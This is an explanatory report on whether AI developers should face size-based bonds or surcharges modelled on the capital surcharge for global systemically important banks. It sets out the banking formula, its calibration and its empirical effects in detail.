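# Systemic-importance surcharges on developers of widely deployed AI models

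## The idea of a size-based bond for AI developers

A systemic-importance surcharge would require developers of widely used AI models to set money aside against the harm their models could do, and the sum would grow with how much of the world depends on those models. The sum is tied to size because copies of a model share its faults. A fault that would be a nuisance in a model with a few thousand users could do damage in many places in the same week if hundreds of millions of people used the model.

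The idea is an analogy from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring the largest banks to fund themselves with a larger share of shareholders' money than smaller banks, because the failure of a very large bank hurts everyone who deals with it and many others. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a yearly list of these global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and a formula sets each bank's extra requirement, called a surcharge, according to its importance. Nobody has yet done the same to an AI developer, and the main laws on the most capable AI models contain nothing like it.

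European law comes closest, at least in vocabulary, because it singles out general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure from attack. A developer can meet all of these obligations without setting aside money for victims. American rules are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows the same duties recurring, which are to write a safety plan, publish it, assess the model's dangers and reduce them. Bonds, capital requirements and compulsory insurance are not among these common duties. The heavier state bills failed, while milder ones that matched what companies already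 did became law, which suggests a surcharge would be hard to pass. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's S.B. 53, one of the bills that passed, caps each financial penalty at $1 million.

The comparison with G-SIBs has so far been made only in papers. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) suggest that society might impose obligations that scale with a company's systemic importance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", whose requirements would depend on a laboratory's whole footprint rather than any single model. Mehta's buffers are safeguards such as network isolation, limits on the tools a model may use and compulsory audits, and the scheme starts with models that laboratories use internally. *Agentic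 AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls for a charge that rises as institutions come to rely on the same underlying AI.

### A thousand agents and a thousand stakes

A developer is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. An instance is one running copy of the model, doing one job for one user, and an instance that can act in the world (pay a bill, place an order, change a file) is an agent. When something goes wrong with money that an agent handles for a business, nobody can take the agent to court. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives this as the reason for holding the money for each deal in escrow until the agent has done its part. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) sets out a common standard for escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement, covering a single agent's job from start to finish.

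Suppose that 1,000 agents, all instances of one model, each pay the suppliers of a different business. Each business has asked for a stake of $1,000, because fixing a month of botched payments costs about that much. Each stake looks adequate on its own. Then an update triggers the same flaw in every copy, and all 1,000 agents send payments to the wrong accounts on the same morning. This is correlated defection, in which many instances of one model break their commitments at the same time for the same reason.

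The stakes add up to $1 million, which would be enough if 1,000 failures at once cost 1,000 times as much as one failure, but they probably cost more. A single business whose agent has failed can hire a temporary bookkeeper, but 1,000 businesses could not all find one on the same morning. A supplier who goes unpaid by forty customers on the same day may miss its own payroll, even though it was not party to any of the deals and holds no stake. Each business based its stake on its own loss, and no one in the example calculated, or had a reason to calculate, a stake for all 1,000 agents failing together.

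The gap is wider where one reserve backs promises to many users. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company that offers an agent registers a promise about the agent's behaviour, names a payout for breaking it, and deposits a reserve with an automatic contract. When a user files a challenge, the contract sets one payout aside and pays it if the user proves the breach. The reserve has to cover at least one payout, however many users hold the same promise. A company can deposit more, but if it deposited only the minimum and ten users proved a breach on the same day, nine would receive nothing from the reserve.

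The amount a shared reserve needs to hold depends almost entirely on whether failures are independent. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, at a cost of $1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical month, more than 25 fail less than once in 10,000 months, and $25,000 is nearly always enough. If instead a single cause makes either all of them fail or none, with the same 1 percent chance, the average monthly loss is still $10,000, but it comes as a $1 million loss about once in eight years. An insurer who looked only at the average would charge the same premium in both cases. Finding where real models fall between these cases requires experiments.

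A developer's deployment footprint is how much depends on its models. Part of this is the number of users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. The footprint also includes how many agents are running and what their users allow them to do, because a thousand agents with access to payrolls may matter more than a million people asking for recipes. Finally, it includes how hard the model would be to replace, which financial supervisors in Britain and the EU already have tools to assess. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the substitution assessments and concentration analyses in their operational resilience rules, which focus on what happens to a service if it loses something it depends on, whether that is a database or an AI model.

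### Why a lawsuit afterwards may not be enough

The ordinary remedy for harm is to sue whoever caused it, but a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant has. Developers with a large footprint are often rich companies, yet even they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A party in that position is judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this affects its behaviour before any accident happens. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. Suppose the possible loss is $5 billion and the yearly chance of it is one in a thousand. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the utility's expected liability is only $100,000 a year because it can lose no more than it owns. It may therefore build a plant that it should not build and spend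 too little on running it safely.

Society wants the utility to choose the level of care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The utility instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·min(*y*, *h*), where *y* is the value of its assets. Whenever *y* is smaller than *h*, the utility takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough it takes none.

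Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this to AI developers and argues that no AI company is likely to be able to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The company therefore has too little reason to be careful, and its victims would also not be fully compensated.

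Stricter liability alone does not fix either problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence. Its summary describes failures too large for any "victim, deployer, or insurer" to absorb, yet the key provisions listed there include no bond and no duty to hold capital or insurance. Shavell found that judgment-proofness weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under a negligence rule, because a careful party owes nothing under the latter. The Institute's answer is that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a few laboratories. That seems right, but under the bill a developer would owe the full damages and might be able to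 pay only a fraction of them.

### Four ways to have the money ready

Capital is the funding a firm gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs the firm's own losses before its creditors lose anything. A bond is money or safe assets the firm places with a third party and forfeits to others if a stated harm occurs. The assets have to be safe because a developer's own shares would fall when the bond came due. With liability insurance, the firm pays a premium and an insurer pays the victims, up to a limit. A levy is due whether or not any harm occurs. American banks pay one to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures their depositors. Friedman notes that the agency sets each bank's share with formulas that combine financial and risk measures.

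The G-SIB surcharge requires banks to hold extra capital, which suits banks because much of the damage from a bank's failure spreads through the people to whom it owes money. An AI developer's model could do great harm to strangers while the developer's accounts still looked healthy. Extra capital would help those strangers only indirectly, by keeping the developer solvent until they sued, and they would have to compete with its other creditors for payment. A bond is closer to what they need, so people who care about victims and start from the bank analogy tend to end up proposing one. Its drawback is that the money held in it can't be used for anything else in the meantime.

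Insurance ties up much less of a developer's money than a bond, but an insured firm has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the outcome as a contest between this effect and the insurer's efforts to counter it through deductibles, premiums that depend on conduct, inspections and refusals to cover. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, sees real potential for insurers to make frontier developers safer, but only under a carefully designed mandate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance does better than a minimum asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but may do worse if they cannot. It is far from clear whether an outsider can tell how carefully a laboratory has trained a model.

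### What the money would be for

A surcharge could be meant to make the developer take more care, to compensate victims, or to discourage excessive reliance on one model. These aims are easy to confuse, and they can require quite different amounts.

Inducing care may take a smaller bond than compensating victims in full. Shavell's 2005 paper gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 lowers its probability from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with 20 to lose saves 1 on average by taking the precaution, so will not take it. Someone with 50 to lose saves 2.50, so will. A rule that admits only people with at least 50 to lose therefore secures the right amount of care, although it can leave a victim uncompensated for half of the loss. The numbers favor this conclusion, but Shavell's general result is similar. Judged by incentives alone, the best minimum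 is below the full harm, because a higher one excludes people whose activity would have been worth its risk.

Shavell also notes that the best minimum is higher because firms can raise money, and that the case for a minimum is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can consider the danger when deciding what to buy. On that reasoning, a surcharge should depend more on the harm a model could do to outsiders, like the unpaid suppliers in the example above, than on the harm it could do to its subscribers.

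Fully compensating victims requires a larger bond, because the bond has to be as large as the harm. Shavell doubted that courts were a good way to do this in any case, citing a survey in which American victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid, with lawyers and others taking the rest.

The sum that would discourage reliance on one model has no fixed relation to the harm. The incentive depends on how much the charge rises when the developer takes on its next large customer, so a modest levy with a steep scale might do more than a large flat bond. Bank regulators do something similar by keeping the top step of the G-SIB scale empty, so that the largest bank would face a higher surcharge if it grew further. Spreading customers among developers may not make joint failure much rarer. Mehta gives the example of a trick that gets past one laboratory's safeguards and also works on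 similar systems elsewhere. In that case, each developer would have fewer customers, but the possible disaster would be about the same size.

The aims can also conflict. Only the two or three richest developers might be able to post a bond large enough to compensate every victim, and if the rule drove out their smaller rivals, everyone would depend more on the developers that remained. Scaling the bond with a developer's footprint reduces this problem, provided that footprint can be defined.

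A regulator setting a size-based bond must determine what to measure, how to convert the measurement into a dollar amount, and whether any developer has that much money. Banking has worked out answers to the first two questions. It helps less with the third, because a failed bank's creditors can lose no more than it owes them, whereas nothing on a developer's balance sheet shows the most harm its model could do.

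## How the capital surcharge on the largest banks is calculated

In 2007 and 2008 several very large financial firms failed or nearly failed, and governments spent public money to keep others open because they feared that a collapse would harm everyone else. *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, which the Federal Reserve published in 2015 to explain its figures, gives the clearest account of how this led to a surcharge. Like the utility in Shavell's example, large firms had too little reason to guard against their own failure, since much of the damage would fall on other people. Further rescues would make this worse, because a bank that expects one can take more risk, and lenders who expect one will charge it less interest than its smaller rivals. Supervisors had also been checking banks one at a time, with too little attention to how one bank's failure would affect the others.

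In 2010 the US Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to set stricter capital standards for large firms that rise with each firm's systemic importance. Later that year the Group of Twenty, the forum of the largest economies, endorsed a similar international plan. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote the method for calculating the surcharge, and national supervisors put it into their own rules.

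The surcharge's main purpose is to make the failure of a very large bank less likely. The Federal Reserve also names two lesser purposes, which are to give banks a reason to shrink and to offset the cheaper borrowing that comes from seeming too big to fail. It does not list compensating people harmed by a bank's failure as a purpose.

### Capital before the surcharge

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and the rest with capital. Regulators set the capital requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each asset in proportion to its risk. A bank full of government bonds therefore needs less capital than a bank of the same size that lends to property developers. Under the Basel Committee's standards, every bank must have common equity (ordinary shareholders' money) of at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets,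 plus a buffer of 2.5 percent.

The surcharge is added to these requirements, and banks must meet it with common equity alone. For a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the ordinary 7 percent comes to $105 billion, and each additional percentage point adds $15 billion. A bank that falls short can stay open, but under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, it must agree with its supervisor on a plan to rebuild its capital, and it faces limits on dividends until the capital is rebuilt.

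### Scoring a bank

The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The percentage depends on a score for the harm that the bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the Basel Committee's international rulebook that contains the method, explicitly excludes the likelihood of failure from the score. The bank's riskiness affects the surcharge through the risk-weighted assets instead.

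Five categories each make up 20 percent of the score, and thirteen indicators fill them in.

| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims outside the home country (10%); liabilities outside the home country (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held against other financial firms (6.67%); liabilities to other financial firms (6.67%); securities outstanding (6.67%) |
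| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for customers (6.67%); payments handled (6.67%); new shares and bonds underwritten (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives (6.67%); "Level 3" assets, which have no market price, so that the bank must estimate their value (6.67%); trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67%) |

Each category stands for a way a failure spreads. When a large bank stops working, other banks cannot quickly take over everything it did. If it operates in many countries, their authorities have to coordinate to wind it up. Interconnectedness matters because the bank's trading partners may get into trouble too. Substitutability matters because its customers may struggle to find someone else to process their payments or look after their securities. A complex bank takes longer and costs more to wind up.

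For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount, in euros, by the total for a sample of banks and multiplies the result by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for size. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and banks that national supervisors have added. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, using the weights in the table, then averages the five categories and rounds to a whole number. Without a cap described below, a bank that was alone in the sample would score 10,000.

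A bank with 3.0 percent of the sample's total exposures, 4.0 percent of its cross-border activity, 3.2 percent of its interconnectedness, 3.8 percent of its substitutability and 3.0 percent of its complexity has category scores of 300, 400, 320, 380 and 300. The average of the five scores is 340.

The cap applies only to substitutability, where no bank can score more than 500. In 2013 the Committee found that this category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than it had intended. If the bank in the example had 9 percent of the substitutability total instead of 3.8 percent, it would score 444 without the cap and 364 with it. The cap would lower its surcharge by $7.5 billion on $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets. This is odd, since the cap benefits the banks that would be hardest to replace. The Committee has said that it wants a better way to measure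 substitutability so that it can remove the cap. Scoring how hard an AI model is to replace would probably raise similar problems.

### From a score to a sum of money

A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts these banks by score into buckets, each 100 points wide. The last column shows what each surcharge costs a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge (percent of risk-weighted assets) | On $1.5 trillion |
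|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | $52.5 billion |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | $37.5 billion |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | $30 billion |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | $22.5 billion |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | $15 billion |

The bank that scored 340 is in bucket 3. Its surcharge is 2.0 percent, or $30 billion, which raises its common equity requirement from $105 billion to $135 billion.

Because the surcharge rises in steps, a small change in a bank's score can change its capital requirement by billions of dollars or not at all. This bank's score could rise another 89 points without raising its surcharge rate, though the surcharge in dollars would grow with its risk-weighted assets. If its score fell 11 points, to 329, it would need $7.5 billion less capital. To lose those points through size alone, it would have to reduce its share of total exposures from 3.0 to 2.45 percent, which means shedding nearly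 a fifth of its business. If it held 3 percent of the sample's Level 3 assets, it could lose the same 11 points by cutting those assets by a little more than half. That would usually be much easier, because Level 3 assets are a small part of what banks own.

If a bank grew into the empty bucket 5, the Committee would add a bucket 6 with a surcharge of 4.5 percent. It would keep adding buckets in steps of one percentage point, so that no bank could reach a top bucket and then grow further without facing a higher surcharge. A bank that moves to a higher bucket has 12 months to meet the higher requirement. One that moves to a lower bucket can use the lower surcharge immediately, unless its national authority delays the change.

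Supervisors can add a bank that scored below 130 to the list, or propose a different surcharge from the one the score implies. The Committee expects them to do this rarely. They must base their argument on the harm a failure would do, not its likelihood, and support it with documented evidence, such as evidence of a restructuring that the indicators do not yet reflect. A supervisor who wants a lower surcharge for a bank from its own country needs a stronger case than one who wants a higher surcharge, and the reverse applies to supervisors from other countries. This makes it harder for a country to favor its own banks or burden a rival's. The Financial Stability Board and national authorities make the final decision after consulting the Committee.

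Outsiders can check most of this calculation because banks with more than €200 billion in exposures must publish their thirteen indicators, and the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and the bucket thresholds with each year's list.

### Who is on the list

In November 2025, the Financial Stability Board (2025) named 29 banks, the same ones as the year before, using data from the end of 2024. Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and their surcharge increases take effect on January 1, 2027. S&P Global (2025) listed Citigroup and HSBC as already in bucket 3. Deutsche Bank moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1, according to the finance blog Awesome Capital (2025). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in bucket 4, the highest in use.

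A newer list came out on November 25, 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that it has the same 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3, so its surcharge will rise to 2 percent, and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group moved down to bucket 1, where the surcharge is 1 percent. JPMorgan is still the only bank in bucket 4, and bucket 5 is still empty. Bucket 3 has five banks, bucket 2 has seven and bucket 1 has 16. In both years the Financial Stability Board attributed the changes in scores mainly to complexity, which suggests that what banks hold and trade now moves them between buckets more than their size does.

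A G-SIB must also hold a minimum amount of capital and debt that can absorb losses if it fails, plan for its own winding-up, and meet stricter expectations for how it manages risk. Only the surcharge rises with the bank's score.

### Why 340 points should mean 2 percent

Nothing in the scoring explains why a bank with 340 points should hold an extra 2 percent instead of 1 or 10. The Federal Reserve justified its figures with what it calls the expected impact approach. The expected loss from a bank is the probability that it fails, *p*, multiplied by the loss to society if it does, *H*. Since the failure of a G-SIB would do more harm than that of an ordinary large bank, the G-SIB has to be less likely to fail, by enough to make the two expected losses equal:

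*p*(G-SIB) × *H*(G-SIB) = *p*(reference) × *H*(reference)

The reference bank is just below the level of systemic importance at which regulators would worry. If the failure of a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) would do twice as much harm as the reference bank's, the G-SIB should be half as likely to fail. To turn this into an amount of capital, the Federal Reserve needed to know how much harm each bank's failure could do and how far additional capital lowers the chance of failure.

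For the harm it used the scores, assuming that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage. For the effect of capital it looked at history. It took the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banking companies from 1987 to 2014, expressed them as percentages of risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5 percent of results:

*y* = 2.18 × ln(*x*) − 4.36

Here *x* is the percentage of cases in which a bank did as badly as *y* or worse. When *x* is 1, the loss is 4.36 percent, so a bank loses at least that much in about one year in a hundred. When *x* is 0.1, the loss is about 9.4 percent, which a bank reaches or exceeds in about one year in a thousand.

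Suppose a bank fails when its capital ratio falls to some level *f*. If its ratio is now *k*, it fails in a year when it loses *k* − *f* or more. Putting that loss into the curve and solving for *x* gives the chance of failure:

*x* = exp((*f* + 4.36 − *k*) ÷ 2.18)

If the bank adds *s* percentage points of capital, *k* rises by *s* and the chance of failure shrinks by a factor of exp(−*s* ÷ 2.18). Neither *f* nor the original *k* affects that factor. This is convenient, because nobody has to agree on the exact point at which a bank fails. One extra percentage point of capital cuts the chance of failure by about 37 percent, and halving it takes about 1.5 points, wherever the bank started. The surcharge that equalises the expected losses is therefore:

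*s* = 2.18 × ln(*H*(G-SIB) ÷ *H*(reference))

The Federal Reserve gave the reference bank the cut-off score, 130. The failure of the bank in the example, which scores 340, would do about 2.6 times as much harm as the failure of the reference bank. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 2.6, about 0.96, by the slope of 2.18 gives a surcharge of 2.1 percent, close to the 2.0 percent in the table. The slope is an estimate with a 99 percent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 2.4, which for this bank means a surcharge between 1.8 and 2.3 percent.

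The choice of reference bank affects the surcharge far more than the slope does. The Federal Reserve considered four candidates, and applying the formula to the same bank with each candidate's score gives very different surcharges.

| Reference bank | Its score | Surcharge for a bank scoring 340 | On $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 10.3% | $155 billion |
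| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.9% | $88 billion |
| The highest-scoring US bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.1% | $62 billion |
| A bank exactly at the cut-off | 130 | 2.1% | $31 billion |

The last row is well justified, because if the reference bank scored below the cut-off, an ordinary bank just under the cut-off could pose a larger expected loss than a G-SIB was allowed to. But this argument doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. In the 2015 estimates, the lowest-scoring American G-SIB had 146 points and the next bank had 51, so any cut-off in between would have produced the same list of eight G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve chose 130, near the top of that gap, to match the international standard. A cut-off of 52 would have added two percentage points to every surcharge the formula produces and roughly doubled the one in the example. The statistics are therefore a much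 better basis for setting the differences between banks' surcharges than for setting their overall level.

The Federal Reserve acknowledged weaknesses in its data. Government rescues in 2008 prevented some bank losses, and banks that fail drop out of the record, which removes some of the worst quarters. Both make the record understate the risk of large losses, while newer rules should make such losses rarer in future. The paper simply assumes that these errors roughly cancel out. The data also include few losses big enough to destroy a very large bank, so the curve is least reliable for the banks that matter most. A failure twice as large probably does more than twice the damage, partly because selling a huge portfolio in a hurry pushes prices down further.

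These doubts influenced the design of the buckets. Because the formula is logarithmic, the surcharge it implies rises more slowly at higher scores, so the formula by itself would justify wider buckets for bigger banks. The Federal Reserve kept every bucket 100 points wide so that the largest banks could not grow much without adding capital. It also gave every G-SIB a surcharge of at least 1 percent, although the formula implies only about 0.3 percent for Bank of New York Mellon, which had 149 points. It reasoned that smaller surcharges would not be worth the fixed cost of imposing them, and that nobody can know in advance exactly where the line between a G-SIB and an ordinary bank will lie when a bank fails.

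The Federal Reserve also considered setting the surcharge by weighing all the costs and benefits to society, or setting it just high enough to cancel the advantage of seeming too big to fail. On the first approach, a Basel Committee study had found that net benefits were greatest when common equity was 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, which could imply a surcharge of up to 6 percent. Both approaches required more precise estimates for individual banks than anyone could make. The cost-benefit approach also fitted the law less well, because Congress had asked the Federal Reserve to reduce risk to financial stability rather than to maximize net benefits.

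The expected impact approach would be hard to apply to AI developers, who have nothing like 28 years of profits and losses at 50 similar firms. A more basic difficulty is that capital protects a bank directly, by letting it survive losses that would otherwise ruin it, while money in a bond can make harm from a model less likely only by making the developer more careful. That effect is far harder to estimate.

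### The American second method

The eCFR's *GSIB surcharge*, the official online text of the federal rule, requires American G-SIBs to calculate two scores and meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 1 is the Basel score. Method 2 replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods, mostly from other financial firms. These lenders can withdraw their money quickly, and the Federal Reserve was concerned that when they do, credit markets freeze and banks have to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

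Method 2 also uses fixed coefficients instead of shares. The eCFR's *Method 2 score* (2015) assigns a coefficient to each of nine indicators, and the bank multiplies it by its own amount in billions of dollars. A billion dollars of total exposures adds about 0.04 points, while a billion dollars of Level 3 assets adds 1.6, or 36 times as much. For the funding part, the regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, instead divides a bank's weighted short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $300 billion of weighted short-term funding and $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets would get 70 points.

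*The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the method 2 coefficients, which divides each indicator's Basel weight by the average of the sample totals for 2012 and 2013, converted into dollars, and then doubles the result. The doubling makes scores under method 2 much higher. The method 2 surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points, even above 530, where the Basel scale is steeper. In the 2015 estimates, JPMorgan scored 473 under method 1 and 857 under method 2, for surcharges of 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Morgan Stanley's surcharge was 1.0 percent under method 1 and 3.0 percent under method 2, while Bank of New York Mellon's was 1.0 percent under both.

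### Shares against fixed amounts

A score based on shares and a score based on fixed amounts can be equal in one year and far apart ten years later. Suppose every bank doubles in size over a decade, and the bank in the example starts with a score of 340 and a surcharge of 2.0 percent on either scale. Its share has not changed, so its relative score is still 340 and its surcharge is still 2.0 percent. That surcharge now comes to $60 billion instead of $30 billion, because the bank's risk-weighted assets have doubled to $3 trillion. Its absolute score, leaving the funding part aside, would double to 680, which means a surcharge of 3.5 percent on the method 2 scale, or $105 billion.

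Which result is right depends on why the banks grew. If prices and incomes doubled too, this bank's failure would do about as much damage relative to the economy as before, so the relative score is the better measure. If banking doubled while the rest of the economy stayed the same size, the failure would do much more damage, but the relative score would not change. A bank's relative score can also change because of what happens at other banks. If the sample's totals fell by 10 percent because rivals were shrinking, a bank that stayed the same size would go from 340 to 378.

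With an absolute score, a bank's managers can work out next year's score from their own plans, without guessing what 74 competitors will do. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) gives this predictability as the reason for fixing the totals in method 2. The drawback is that scores drift over time. Campbell and colleagues, who write for the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, calculate that a bank with a constant share of the world market would have seen its method 2 score for size rise by 29 percent. They put the average surcharge on American G-SIBs in 2026 at 2.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent under method 1, and blame economic growth for the rise in surcharges.

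The drift does not explain most of that gap, because method 2 was already about that much stricter at the start. Applying the two scales to the Federal Reserve's estimates from 2015 gives the same eight banks a simple average of 1.4 percent under method 1 and 2.7 percent under method 2. The Federal Reserve had intended method 2 to be stricter for most of them. Drift may instead have cancelled out reductions that the banks would otherwise have received for changing their business.

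The Federal Reserve acknowledged the problem in 2015 and promised to review the coefficients periodically. In March 2026 it proposed adjusting them every year for real economic growth and inflation. A bank's score would then rise if the bank grew faster than the economy, even if all its rivals grew just as fast. Whether to measure growth against the economy or against rivals would matter more for AI developers than it does for banks, because use of AI models has been growing much faster than the economy. A score based only on each developer's share of the total would not reflect growth common to all of them.

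## What the surcharge did to banks, and why insurers were spared it

The case for a similar surcharge on AI developers depends partly on whether the surcharge worked on banks. National supervisors began phasing it in during 2016, and economists have since studied it in several ways. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) reviews thirteen of these studies and adds its own test.

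### Safer banks, and some lost lending

The evidence on safety is mostly favorable. In Migueis and Peirce's review, Goel and colleagues (2019) found that G-SIBs became less likely to get into distress after the surcharge was introduced, and Behn and Schramm (2021) found that banks took less risk once they were on the list. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the surcharge, because in the same years regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements, tested large banks against hypothetical recessions and told them to plan for their own winding-up. Dzhagityan and Orekhov (2022) credit the surcharge together with other reforms, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more specific conclusion.

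Gündüz (2023) found that when a bank's surcharge went up, the price of insuring against its default also rose for a while, although more capital should make default less likely. Investors may have taken the higher surcharge as bad news about the bank.

Favara and colleagues (2021) found that G-SIBs lent less to companies after the surcharge, but total lending to companies did not fall because borrowers went to other banks. The harm to borrowers therefore seems to have been small. Degryse and colleagues (2023) also found that banks lent less after joining the list of G-SIBs, but attributed most of the drop to stricter supervision rather than the surcharge. A regulator worried that too much depends on a few firms might even welcome borrowers switching banks. Borrowers could switch only because other banks could make the same loans, and a business that has built its work around one AI model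 may find it harder to move.

It is less clear that the surcharge made the banks themselves less important. Violon and colleagues (2020) found that banks expanded more slowly after joining the list. Goel and colleagues (2022) found that less profitable banks shrank in response to higher surcharges, while profitable ones kept becoming more important. That makes sense, because a surcharge gives a bank reason to shrink only if the extra business earns less than the extra capital costs. The firms a regulator most wants to restrain may therefore be the ones that can best afford the surcharge.

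Migueis and Peirce report that, across the whole sample of large banks, total exposures grew by 48.5 percent between 2013 and 2021 and assets in custody more than doubled. Because most indicators grew faster than the world economy and inflation combined, they infer that the surcharge did little to limit growth. The three complexity indicators grew least. Trading and available-for-sale securities grew by 11.9 percent and Level 3 assets by 4.8 percent, while the face value of privately negotiated derivatives fell by 9.7 percent. The surcharge may have contributed to this, but regulators were also tightening the rules on derivatives at the time.

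### Tidying up in December

American banks calculate their scores each year from figures for December 31, so a bank can lower its score by being smaller on that day. Behn and colleagues (2022) found that G-SIBs cut back a range of activities at the end of the year. Garcia and colleagues (2023) found the same, with the biggest cuts in derivatives and in dealings with other financial firms. Work on the American G-SIBs alone also shows derivatives falling in the last quarter. Derivatives are convenient to cut because two banks with offsetting contracts can agree to cancel them, which lowers the face value but hardly changes the risk.

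For a bank near the boundary between two surcharge bands, a small change in score can change the capital it needs by billions of dollars. Suppose an American bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 331 under method 2, just inside the band where the surcharge is 2.0 percent. Each billion dollars of claims outside its home country adds about 0.093 points. If it holds $22 billion less of these claims on December 31 than in November, its score falls to 329 and its surcharge to 1.5 percent. It then needs $7.5 billion less capital, and it can rebuild the claims in January.

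Migueis and Peirce looked for signs that banks limit their growth as they approach the upper line of their bucket. They used yearly figures from 2013 to 2021 for 40 banks with scores of at least 100, a total of 276 observations. They counted a bank as close to the upper line if its score was within about 5 percent of it, which in the lowest bucket means a score between 220 and 229. They also identified banks just above the lower line of their bucket, which could earn a smaller surcharge by shrinking slightly. They then compared how fast each of the twelve indicators in use at the time grew at these banks and at the others, allowing for differences between years and between banks.

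Trading and available-for-sale securities grew 18.7 percentage points more slowly at banks near the upper line, but this estimate shrank to 5.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when Migueis and Peirce stopped controlling for lasting differences between banks. Only two of the 24 estimates in their main analysis are significant at the usual 5 percent level, barely more than chance alone would produce. The other significant estimate is the opposite of the expected effect, with banks just above a lower line increasing their total exposures 3.5 points faster than the rest. In a separate test on the eight American G-SIBs, they found some signs of restraint in trading securities and short-term funding, but they had only 40 observations. Migueis and Peirce call the evidence limited.

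Their test compares one year-end with the next, so it cannot distinguish a bank that shrank for good from one that began shrinking temporarily for the reporting date. Studies that tracked banks within the year have stronger evidence, and they found mostly temporary reductions.

### The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), published in March, proposed to address both the year-end cuts and the drift in method 2 scores. The table combines the proposal's outline with figures from *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day.

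| Part of method 2 | Rule since 2015 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Fixed | One cut by a factor of 1.2, then a yearly adjustment for the growth of the US economy, including inflation, averaged over three years |
| Steps in the surcharge | 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points of score | 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points |
| Some indicators, such as claims abroad and dealings with other financial firms | Amount at year-end | Average of daily or monthly amounts over the year |
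| Short-term funding | Amount divided by risk-weighted assets, now about 30 percent of all method 2 points | Dollar amount, set to give about 20 percent of the points |

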